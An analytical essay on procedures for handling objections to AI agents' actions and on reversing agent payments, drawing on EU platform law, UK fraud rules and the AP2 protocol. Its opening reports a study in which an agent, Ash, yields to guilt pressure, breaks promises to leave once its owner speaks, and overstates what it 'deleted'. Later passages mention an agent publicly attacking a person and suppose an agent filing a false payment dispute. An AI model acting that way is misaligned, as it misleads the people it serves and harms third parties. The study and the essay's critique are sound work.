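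Ash could not leave, because only an administrator could remove it. It announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but replied whenever somebody new addressed it. Alex treated each reply as further harm: "The longer you stay, the more violated I feel." Another researcher, Adam, then noticed that Ash could still identify Alex, although it had said the record was gone. Ash explained accurately that it had cleaned its files but that the names remained in the text of the current session, though this sounded evasive.

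After more than an hour, Chris stepped in. He told Ash that the server belonged to Ash and that it should kick out anyone who wanted it to leave. Ash replied, "Understood. I'll stay."

Shapira and colleagues conclude that the agent "conflates remediation with obedience". Repairing the harm required only removing Alex's name from the public post, whereas obedience has no natural limit, because the other person can always ask for more. The researchers suggest that the model's training to be helpful and to respond to distress let Alex exploit it.

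The diagnosis fits most of the exchange, but not all of it. Ash refused to hand over its full memory file, and it still refused to delete the file when Alex offered forgiveness in return. So it had some limits, but they were odd ones. It protected its own memory but gave up its usefulness to everyone else on the server, though Chris would presumably have minded the second loss more. The training explanation is plausible but untested, since the researchers did not run the same conversation with other models or with different instructions.

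The study was exploratory and looked for failures, which a single example can establish, so it can't show how often agents behave like this. Alex was deliberately testing whether guilt would extract concessions, so the case is weak evidence of how an agent would treat an upset person who wanted only to have their name removed. The researchers also ignored OpenClaw's security advice, which warns against exposing an agent to several users when the owner may not trust all of them. Newer models may be harder to pressure.

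The end of the case should worry a sincere objector as much as the middle worries an owner. Ash's promises to leave lasted only until its owner, Chris, spoke, because nothing outside the conversation enforced them. Chris's instruction would also have removed Alex from the server without anyone asking whether the complaint was justified, though Alex had been right about the original post. The account of the case lists what Ash deleted from its private files but doesn't record whether Alex's name was ever removed from the public page.

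### A procedure for objections

An agent needs a procedure that gives a person like Alex the repair without giving them control. It could have seven steps.

1. Acknowledge the objection. The agent replies at once with a reference number, the name of whoever will decide, and a time by which they will do so. It makes no other promises at this stage.
2. Identify the contested action. "You are wrecking my garden" might refer to the fence, the noise or a delivery left on the lawn. If the records don't make it clear, the agent asks one question.
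3. Pause the action if pausing is cheap. This comes before any investigation, because the action may otherwise take effect while the agent is still looking things up. If a pause would be expensive or dangerous, the agent brings in a person immediately.
4. Check the claim. The agent compares it with evidence that does not come from the entry in dispute.
5. Offer a proportionate remedy. This is the smallest change that would end the harm the person describes, and it comes from a list that the principal has approved in advance.
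6. Refer the rest. Any demand that is not on the list goes to a reviewer, together with the whole exchange, and so does any rejection of the offer.
7. Report the outcome. The agent says what has changed, what has not, and where the person can take the matter next.

Ash would have hidden the post in the first minute, removed Alex's name, and passed the demand about its memory to Chris. It would never have discussed leaving the server, because that was not on any list.

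The check in step four works for factual objections but poorly for objections about values. *Contesting Artificial Moral Agents* (Aijaz, 2024) lists five grounds on which outsiders might challenge a machine's moral decisions. One is that material information was inaccurate or missing, which an agent can often investigate. Another is that the decision was unethical under some accepted theory. An agent should refer this second kind of objection, because its principal may reasonably hold a different theory and the agent should not settle the disagreement in either person's favour.

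Step five needs a firm rule that the agent should not improve its offer just because the objector has turned it down, or it will end up where Ash did. But people often have good reason to refuse a first offer. For example, redacting a name achieves little if other sites have already copied the post. A new fact of this kind should reopen the offer, while repeating the objection should only send the case to the reviewer. Distress is some evidence of how much the harm matters to the person, so it could reasonably move their case up the queue, but it doesn't justify a larger remedy.

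The report in step seven has to be literally true. Much of Ash's trouble came from saying that it had "deleted" its memory when it had only removed names from a file. The harness should confirm each change before the agent reports it, and the agent should also say what remains: "We have removed your name from the post. It is still in this conversation and in our email log."

The channel for objections can also be attacked. In another of Shapira and colleagues' tests, a researcher who did not own the agents sent one of them ten emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes each, and the mail server stopped working. An operator that invites strangers to send deeds and photographs should collect them through a form that limits file size.

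### Who should review

Somebody has to decide what the procedure leaves open, and there are five candidates. The platform in this list is a service the agent works through, such as GitHub or the online marketplace where Mr Keane's agent found the contractor. The times are rough estimates for a dispute like the one over the fence.

| Reviewer | Speed | Knowledge | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | Seconds | Has the job's records but not the neighbour's evidence | None, since it acts for the principal |
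| The principal | Minutes to days | Knows what he wants and can ask the neighbour | Little, since he pays for any delay |
| The operator | Hours to days | Can see what the agent did but knows little about the fence | Some, but the principal is its customer |
| The platform | Hours to weeks | Can see accounts, messages and earlier complaints | Some, but it earns money from the activity |
| An outside body | Weeks to months | Knows what both sides submit and may have expertise | The most |

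Independence and speed conflict. The EU has dealt with this problem on a large scale in its Digital Services Act, which governs how online platforms handle people's posts and accounts. Under Article 20, a platform must let people complain about a decision free of charge for at least six months after making it. Both people whose posts it removed and people who reported posts it left up can complain. The platform must give reasons for its answer. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform may not rely solely on automated means to make them.

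Article 21 lets a person who is still dissatisfied take the dispute to an outside body. National regulators certify these bodies, which must be independent of both sides, and the complainant chooses among them. The body normally has 90 days to decide, and up to 180 in very complex cases. It can't impose its decision on the platform. If the complainant wins, the platform pays the body's fees and the complainant's reasonable expenses. A complainant who loses doesn't have to reimburse the platform unless they clearly acted in bad faith.

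Figures from the European Commission suggest that both stages correct many decisions. Platforms reversed about 30% of the decisions that users challenged through internal complaints. In the first half of 2025, the outside bodies overturned the platform's decision in about half of the disputes they closed concerning Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. These percentages don't measure how often platforms are wrong, because people mostly challenge decisions they think they can overturn. They also don't show that the outside bodies judge better, since those bodies see only the few disputes that people pursue. But the second figure suggests that a company's own review leaves many mistakes in place.

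For the fence, 90 days is far too long unless the crew waits. The Act doesn't require a platform to suspend its decision during a complaint, so a removed post normally stays down in the meantime. That is tolerable for most posts because they are easy to restore. An agent's action may be permanent, so the agent has to pause before the review starts. While the crew waits, there is time for a slower and more independent reviewer.

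The agent should not review the objection itself, because it relies on the disputed entry and works for one of the parties. It may also give way to whoever pushes hardest, as Ash showed. Mr Keane should normally review the objection first. He is not neutral, but he can settle the matter immediately by agreeing with the neighbour, and he will often prefer that to a quarrel over a fence. The software company is a poor judge of ownership but a better judge of complaints about the agent's conduct, such as that it ignored a hold or misled someone.

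If Mr Keane and the neighbour still disagree, an outsider should decide. For a boundary, that could be a surveyor whom both accept. The EU's rule on fees would suit this case: Mr Keane would pay the surveyor if the neighbour was right, and the neighbour would owe Mr Keane nothing for an honest mistake. But a surveyor might cost several hundred dollars, which is a lot for a fence, so Mr Keane will have to decide most such disputes himself, with a small-claims court as the last resort.

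An outside body might use its own AI system to decide within minutes whether a hold should continue. This could keep much of the speed of an agent's review without the agent's loyalty to the principal. The system would suit the narrow question of whether the evidence justifies waiting, and a person could still decide ownership. But it would have only the documents each side submitted, and nobody has shown that people in the neighbour's position would trust it.

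Any referral has to reach someone answerable for the result, which technical standards don't guarantee. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that current protocols can show that a system authorised an agent to act, but not who is legally responsible for the agent. It proposes a register that ties each agent to an identified legal person. For a small operator, naming a person in the acknowledgement would achieve most of this.

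The rules also have to settle what happens if the reviewer is slow. If the hold lapsed after a week, Mr Keane could win by leaving the email unread. If it lasted until he decided, the neighbour could delay the job for months by never sending his evidence. Whichever side causes the delay should therefore bear the consequences. The hold ends if the neighbour misses the deadline for his evidence, but if he meets it and Mr Keane does nothing, the crew keeps waiting.

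### The neighbour's email

The neighbour emails at 1 p.m. on Wednesday with four requests. He wants the crew stopped and the manager's file corrected. He wants the agent to delete the photograph of the notice tied to the fence, because it shows his kitchen window. He also wants $500 for the upset.

Within a minute, the agent replies that it has received his objection to job MC-207, that Mr Keane will decide, and that he will get the decision by noon on Friday. The contested action is the removal at 8 a.m. on Thursday. Changing the date is free until 5 p.m., so the harness puts the removal on hold, and the agent moves the crew to the following Thursday under Mr Keane's standing instruction. It tells the tenants that the date has changed. The boiler repair goes ahead.

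The agent then checks the claim. The land register shows where the boundary runs but not who owns the fence. The entry in Mr Keane's file comes from a list that a previous manager typed up, with no deed or receipt to support it. This leaves Mr Keane's side with very little evidence, though it doesn't prove the neighbour right. The agent asks the neighbour to send any evidence he has by Thursday evening.

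The agent's offer covers three of his four requests. The crew will wait, the file will describe the ownership as disputed, and nobody will use the photograph except to show that the notice went up. The agent doesn't delete the photograph, because it may be needed if the neighbour later says nobody warned him. It offers him a copy with the window blurred, for anyone else who has to see it. The $500 isn't on the approved list, so the agent passes that request to Mr Keane without comment.

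Suppose the neighbour answers that this isn't good enough and that the agent must cancel all work on the block. The agent forwards the reply to Mr Keane and tells the neighbour it has done so, without adding to its offer.

On Thursday afternoon, the neighbour sends a receipt for twelve fence panels, dated 2009. Mr Keane counts twelve panels from the garden, rings the neighbour, and cancels the removal. He declines to pay the $500, since nobody has touched the fence. On Friday morning the agent checks the contractor's calendar to confirm that the crew isn't coming, corrects the file on Mr Keane's instructions, and writes to the neighbour with the outcome and the reasons. If the receipt had been for a shed, Mr Keane could have pointed this out and kept the new date, and the neighbour would have had until the following Thursday to find a surveyor or go to court.

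## Undoing an action: what payment systems show

When Mr Keane cancels the removal, the fence is safe but the contractor still has the $600 deposit. Sending it back would be a reversal, because it would restore both accounts. If the contractor keeps the money and the software company pays Mr Keane $600 for its agent's mistake, that is compensation. The payment is final once neither Mr Keane nor his bank can take it back without the contractor's consent.

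Finality lets the recipient of a payment rely on it. A contractor who knows he can keep a deposit, for example, can safely turn away other work for the day of the job. Designers of payment systems have spent decades weighing that certainty against the payer's need to correct mistakes, and they balance the two differently for each kind of payment.

### From authorisation to chargeback

Suppose the agent pays the deposit with Mr Keane's credit card on Monday afternoon. The contractor's bank asks the card issuer, through a network such as Visa, to approve the payment. The issuer agrees and reserves $600 of Mr Keane's credit limit. This step is called authorisation. No money has moved yet, so the contractor can void the payment instead of refunding it.

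Clearing usually follows that evening, when the contractor submits the final amount and the network works out what each bank owes. At settlement, the banks pay each other, and the contractor normally has the money within a day or two. He can still refund it, but a refund is a new payment in the opposite direction.

If the contractor refuses, Mr Keane can dispute the charge with the issuer. Where the network's rules allow a chargeback, the issuer takes the money back from the contractor's bank, which takes it from the contractor. The contractor can respond with evidence, such as a signed contract. If the banks can't agree, the network decides. The banks settle a card payment within days, but the contractor can still lose the money months later.

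### How long a payment stays open

Other payments are harder to undo. The automated clearing house (ACH), which carries most US wages and many bill payments, moves transfers in batches. Either the payer's side pushes the money (a credit) or the payee's side pulls it (a debit). Wires are single bank-to-bank payments, often large, governed by Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code. Instant payments, sent through the FedNow and RTP networks, arrive within seconds at any hour. The table gives the main US rules.

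| Payment | Stopping it beforehand | Disputing or returning it afterwards | Payer's maximum loss if unauthorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card | The merchant can void it before clearing | 60 days from the first statement showing the error (Regulation Z); often 120 days under network rules | $50 |
| Debit card and other consumer transfers | The customer can stop a recurring transfer three business days ahead | 60 days from the statement (Regulation E) | $50 if the customer reports a lost card within two business days of noticing, then $500; no limit on transfers after the 60 days if the customer still hasn't reported the problem |
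| ACH debit | The payer can tell the bank not to pay | Two banking days for most returns; 60 days if a consumer didn't authorise it | As for debit cards, if the payer is a consumer |
| ACH credit | Possible until the bank sends the batch | Five banking days, for errors such as a wrong amount or recipient | As for debit cards, if the payer is a consumer |
| Wire | Possible until the receiving bank accepts the order | Mostly only with that bank's agreement; up to a year to report an unauthorised wire | No fixed cap; the customer may bear it all if the bank followed an agreed, reasonable security procedure |
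| Instant payment | Rarely possible | The sender's bank can ask for the money but can't insist | As for debit cards, if the payer is a consumer |

The boundary between these rules is disputed. Gygi (2025) argues that when a consumer orders a wire, federal law on electronic transfers should still cover the parts of the process other than the wire itself.

Under Regulation E, a bank has ten business days to investigate a reported error. It can usually take up to 45 days, but only if it provisionally credits the customer's account in the meantime.

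Most of these rights concern payments that the payer didn't authorise or that went wrong on the way. Mr Keane authorised the deposit, and the right contractor received the right amount, so most of them don't help him. Only the credit card rules go much further, by also letting a consumer dispute goods or services that they didn't accept or that the merchant didn't deliver as agreed. But Regulation Z's dispute process and Regulation E protect consumers, and Mr Keane is running a business, so he has to rely on the card network's rules and his contract.

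### Holding a suspicious payment

Most bank transfers in Britain arrive almost at once. In authorised push payment (APP) scams, fraudsters trick people into sending money and quickly move it on. The victims order the payments themselves, so protection against unauthorised payments doesn't help them.

HM Treasury's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024), which took effect on 30 October 2024, lets British banks delay a transfer if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. The bank must establish those grounds by the end of the business day after it receives the order. By then it must also tell the payer about the delay, the reasons for it and any information the bank needs. The bank can use the time to question the payer or a relevant third party, but the delay must end by the fourth business day.

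The bank pays any interest and charges that the delay causes its customer, even if the payment was genuine. A memorandum from HM Treasury explains that this should make banks careful about delaying payments. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) confirms that the liability covers a late-payment charge but not the profit from an investment the customer missed. The guidance also requires an objective basis for suspicion, so an unusual payment justifies asking about it, but not necessarily delaying it.

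An agent's operator could copy most of this. The neighbour's statement that he put up the fence himself is an objective reason to wait, four business days is enough time to find a receipt, and the operator can afford a $150 rescheduling fee more easily than the neighbour can. For the neighbour, the power's biggest gap is that only the bank can trigger it.

Nobody knows how well the power works. In *Payments*, a parliamentary answer from June, the Treasury minister Rachel Blake (2026) said that the Treasury doesn't collect data on it. Without that data, nobody can compare the scams that banks stopped with the genuine payments they delayed.

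### Making banks repay victims

Britain's other approach is to let the payment stand and compensate the victim. Since October 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to reimburse people who fall for authorised push payment (APP) scams, up to £85,000 a claim. The sending firm normally has to pay within five business days, and the receiving firm then bears half the cost. The sending firm can deduct up to £100 and refuse customers who didn't take enough care, though neither applies to people whose vulnerability left them less able to protect themselves.

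This compensates the victim, but the fraudster may still have the money. It also changes the incentives of the two firms best placed to stop the payment. Before the duty existed, the firm holding the fraudster's account generally paid nothing.

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the regulator, found that losses in the first year of the duty were about 21% lower than in 2023, a fall of £73 million. Firms spent an extra £44–56 million a year on preventing fraud and handling claims, leaving a net benefit of £17–29 million a year.

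The benefit is less certain than it looks. Losses to international scams, which the duty doesn't cover, rose by £39 million a year between 2023 and 2025. If the duty caused all of that increase, and if scams that victims have yet to report fell as much as the others, the result ranges from a loss of £4 million to a gain of £8 million. Frontier Economics thinks the true figure is probably positive because fraud would otherwise have grown. That is reasonable, but nobody can measure how much fraud would have grown without the duty.

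The fall is also hard to attribute to the duty, since the duty applied to every firm at once. Frontier Economics notes that the firms with the highest fraud rates improved most. The five worst on outgoing payments cut their rates by 43% to 88%, while results at the five best ranged from a 36% cut to a 64% rise. Stronger incentives would produce this pattern, but so would chance, because firms that have had an unusually good or bad year tend to move back towards their usual rate. The firms' own accounts are better evidence, since many said in interviews that the duty had prompted or sped up their new controls.

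Victims now get more of their money back. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that firms returned 88% of the money lost to scams within the duty's scope, or £316 million, in the 18 months to March 2026. They closed 82% of claims within five business days. Frontier Economics reports a lower rate, 65%, up from 54%, because it also counts losses outside the duty's scope, such as many payments to cryptocurrency exchanges. Rates at individual firms ranged from 21% to 94%, partly because firms record claims differently. But one firm rejected more than a quarter of claims for lack of caution and others rejected none for that reason, so the standard of caution is evidently too vague to produce consistent results.

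Critics had worried that people would become careless if they expected a refund. There is no sign that they have, but in January 2025 only 24% of consumers knew the policy existed, so the concern has hardly been tested.

### The merchant's side

Any right to take money back creates a risk for whoever received it. A customer can receive a parcel, tell the card issuer that it never came, and keep both the parcel and the money. Even when the merchant wins the dispute, it has spent time collecting evidence and often paid a fee. Honest customers also dispute valid charges by mistake, for example because they don't recognise a company's name on the statement. Agents will probably make these mistakes more common, since the customer may never have seen the shop that the agent chose.

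It is uncertain how many payment disputes are false. Shaping Tomorrow's *Know Your Agent* (2026) reports that Visa handled more than 106 million disputes in 2025, and TechRound cites a Mastercard report that forecasts 24% growth in chargebacks worldwide over the next few years. Neither figure separates false disputes from justified ones. Companies that sell merchants protection against false disputes publish high estimates of dishonesty, but no one can check them because a lie and an honest complaint can look the same on the form.

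The British scheme has firmer figures, though for a different kind of claim. Firms rejected 0.2% of reimbursement claims, and 0.5% by value, because the customer was falsely claiming to be a victim. These figures are minimums, because some firms suspected more false claims than they could prove. Claimants may have to agree to a police report, which probably deters some liars, while people who dispute card payments usually face nothing comparable.

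For agents, this is another reason to ask objectors for signed statements. It also suggests a time limit on undoing an action. A contractor who could lose his fee four months after a job would charge more or refuse to work for agents.

### Strangers and other people's payments

Suppose the neighbour hears about the deposit on Monday evening and rings Mr Keane's bank. The bank won't discuss the account with him, and the rights in the table belong only to account holders and their banks. The British delay power wouldn't help either, because it requires suspicion of dishonesty by someone other than the payer. Nobody has been dishonest here, and Mr Keane is simply mistaken about a fence.

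Article 4A lets a court, for proper cause, stop someone from ordering a wire, the sender's bank from carrying it out, or the recipient's bank from releasing the money. But a lawyer would cost more than the fence, and the money would arrive long before the hearing.

Payment systems have good reason to exclude strangers, because if anyone could freeze a payment, a disgruntled customer could stop a company from paying its staff. Payments also rarely harm strangers directly, unless the money was theirs. The neighbour cares about what the $600 buys, not who has it, so he needs power over the crew.

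One kind of outsider, the owner of a website that an agent uses, has had more success. In March 2026 a federal court temporarily barred the shopping agent of Perplexity, an AI company, from logging in to people's Amazon accounts, although the customers had asked it to. According to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), the court held that the agent also needed Amazon's permission. The case had reached an appeals court by June. Amazon could object because the agent had to use its website, whereas an agent arranging a fence job doesn't need to use anything the neighbour controls.

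His main remedy is to sue whoever used or built the agent. PYMNTS notes that a California law, AB 316, has made this slightly easier since January 2026. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer argue that the AI itself caused the harm.

### From money to messages, records and fences

Payments are unusually easy to reverse. Any $600 can replace any other $600, and the banks at both ends control the accounts, so they can correct an error even if the recipient doesn't want them to. Few other actions an agent takes have both properties.

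A sent message has neither. Gmail's "Undo Send" delays an email for up to 30 seconds; it doesn't retrieve one already sent. Sending is the commit point, after which the sender can only apologise or send a correction.

Published text is closer to a card payment, because readers get it through a platform. The platform can hide a page without the author's consent and restore it if the complaint fails, much as a bank provisionally credits a customer while it investigates. This would have helped Scott Shambaugh, because the agent that attacked him apologised but left its post online. Hiding a page doesn't remove the copies people have already made. People would also readily misuse the power, as they have with copyright takedowns, so the review has to be quick.

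Deleted records can be easier to recover than money. If the system keeps a copy for 30 days, an operator can restore exactly what the agent removed, whereas recovering a payment may mean persuading the payee to return it. But restoring a record doesn't undo what happened while it was missing. A tenant may still lose a flat because his application was gone for a week. Keeping a copy can itself be harmful, as when someone asks an agent to delete medical details that it should never have kept.

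The fence is the hardest case. If the crew has stored the panels, it can put most of the fence back. If the panels are in a skip, the neighbour can only get money or a new fence. Temporary fencing is the physical equivalent of provisional credit, and it at least keeps his dog in during the dispute.

Compensation would reach him sooner under something like the British duty. The software company would pay for the fence within a few days, up to a cap, and then recover the money from Mr Keane and the contractor. Bearing part of the loss would give the contractor a reason to ask who owned a fence before he took it down, just as receiving banks gained a reason to check who was opening accounts. But a used fence is harder to value than a scam victim's loss, which appears on a bank statement, and a neighbour might exaggerate what his was worth. The duty also works because banks are regulated and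 solvent, and we can't assume that of everyone who runs an agent.

### Recording what the principal authorised

Existing payment rules are hard to apply to payments made by agents, because most of the rules depend on whether the payer authorised the transaction. Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to record this authorisation, and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards.

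AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* uses signed records called mandates. If the principal is present, he sees the final purchase and approves it. If he isn't, the protocol uses a separate procedure.

1. The principal sets limits, such as a maximum price and a type of seller, and approves them on a screen that no language model controls. These limits form "open" mandates, which also contain the agent's public key and should expire as soon as practicable.
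2. The seller signs a checkout that lists the items and the price.
3. The agent signs a checkout mandate and a payment mandate for that purchase. Each contains a hash of the checkout, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the details.
4. The seller checks the purchase against the principal's limits. The company that holds his card details checks the payment, and the card network may do so too. Ordinary software makes these checks, so a persuasive agent can't talk its way past them.
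5. The seller and the payment processor return signed receipts.

In a dispute, these records show what the principal allowed and what the agent bought, but AP2 leaves it to others to decide who should win. Stone (2026), in *ADRP*, a draft protocol with no official standing, objects that earlier designs treat valid cryptographic proof as evidence that the seller kept the bargain. The two are separate, since every mandate can be valid even when the seller ships an empty parcel.

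AP2 would also work as designed in the fence case without helping the neighbour, because Mr Keane did authorise a $600 deposit and the records would prove it. But developers can add their own kinds of limit if they define exactly how software should check them. One such limit could allow the deposit only if there is no hold on job MC-207. The seller's software would then refuse the payment if the neighbour had already objected, though it couldn't retrieve a payment that had gone through.

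The card networks are building similar records. In *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, Mastercard's Pablo Fourez (2026) announced Verifiable Intent, which the company developed with Google. Visa links each agent payment to a verified user and that user's explicit instruction. The law firm FBT Gibbons found that Visa's public rules had expressly covered agent transactions since April 2026, while Mastercard's still didn't mention them. According to the software company TinyFish, neither network has a dispute category for an agent's mistake, so a customer must use one written for human shoppers.

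Payments are even harder to undo in chains of agents. Visa concedes that when agents pay other agents thousands of times an hour, "there's no settled way to unwind a payment that went wrong."

### Who pays when the agent gets it wrong

In the United States, the customer often bears the loss when an agent makes a payment they didn't want. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, explains that under Regulation E, someone who gives an agent their payment credentials has generally authorised whatever it does with them, even if it exceeds its instructions, until they tell the bank that the agent no longer has permission. The Consumer Bankers Association, whose members benefit from this reading, likewise warns that consumers may be liable for their agents' mistakes. Another law firm, Dickinson Bradshaw (2026), points out that Regulation E also requires banks to correct an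 "incorrect" transfer, and asks how the rules would treat a purchase that an agent got wrong.

Credit card charges are easier to dispute. An agent may well have apparent authority to buy, in which case the charge would count as authorised, but Goodwin notes that the customer can still dispute goods they didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed. The merchant then bears the loss, even if it delivered exactly what the agent ordered.

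In April 2026 American Express offered to bear some of these losses. Its *The next generation of commerce* describes a planned scheme that would cover US cardholders when a registered agent departs from an instruction the cardholder has verified, provided the cardholder first tries to return the purchase. The scheme would presumably cover an agent booking a hotel for the wrong night, but it might not cover a disappointing hotel booked after a request for a "really nice" one, because nobody can verify what that meant. Fortune (2026) reported at the time that few people were using agents to shop, so the offer put little of American Express' money at risk.

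The scheme shows that insurers of agents can comfortably cover a measurable difference between the instruction and the result. It wouldn't cover the fence deposit, because the agent did as it was told.

Regulators have mostly asked questions so far. The payments company Chargeflow found no rule or guidance on AI agents from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau as of November 2026. Payment Expert (2026) reports that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority said in March it would consider whether agent payments need new regulation. The same month, the competition authority confirmed that existing consumer law applies to agents' transactions, according to the Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*. HM Treasury has since asked, in a consultation on payment law, whether the rules on consent, authentication and liability need updating.

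One option is to extend the reimbursement duty to agents' errors, but the law firm Freshfields (2026) warns that payment firms' exposure could be significant because agents can authorise payments so quickly. A bank can learn to recognise a fraudster's account, but it has little chance of knowing that a customer's agent has ordered the wrong size of fence panel. The company that runs the agent is better placed to prevent that mistake, so it should bear more of the cost.

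### Getting the fence deposit back

Suppose the agent paid the $600 deposit on Monday and the neighbour objects on Wednesday at 1 p.m. The agent shouldn't ask for the money back while the job is only on hold, because the contractor can apply the deposit to the new date.

When the neighbour produces his receipt and Mr Keane cancels, the contract determines what happens to the deposit. Suppose it lets the contractor keep $200 once he has reserved a day. The agent asks for the other $400 and checks a few days later that it has arrived. If the contractor refuses, Mr Keane's options depend on the payment method. With a card, he can open a dispute and send the issuer the contract and the cancellation email. With a wire, an instant payment or an ACH credit, he would have to persuade the contractor or sue him.

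He would probably get the full $600 fastest by falsely telling the card issuer that he never authorised the payment. An agent whose only goal was to recover the deposit might try this, so the software company should have a person approve any dispute before the agent files it.

Mr Keane bears the $200 because the mistake was in his file. If he had told the agent to wait until Wednesday and it had paid on Monday, he could reasonably have passed the cost on to the software company. The neighbour owes nothing in either case.

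Escrow would avoid some of this. A third party would hold the $600 until the crew started work, and divide it on agreed terms if Mr Keane cancelled. *VCAP-AP2* (Stone, 2026), another draft by the same author, describes how to connect escrow and dispute handling to AP2's mandates. An escrow fee may not be worth paying for a deposit this small, and the contractor still needs some payment for keeping the day free. A card payment with written refund terms is simpler.

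Those terms also affect the neighbour, who will never see them. Suppose the dispute is still unresolved when Mr Keane must cancel or go ahead, and he expects to pay $2,000 if he removes a fence that isn't his. Leaving aside what the removal is worth to him, cancelling is cheaper on average if the chance that the neighbour is right, multiplied by $2,000, exceeds what the contractor keeps. That chance has to be above 30% if the contractor keeps the whole $600, but only above 10% if the contractor keeps $200.
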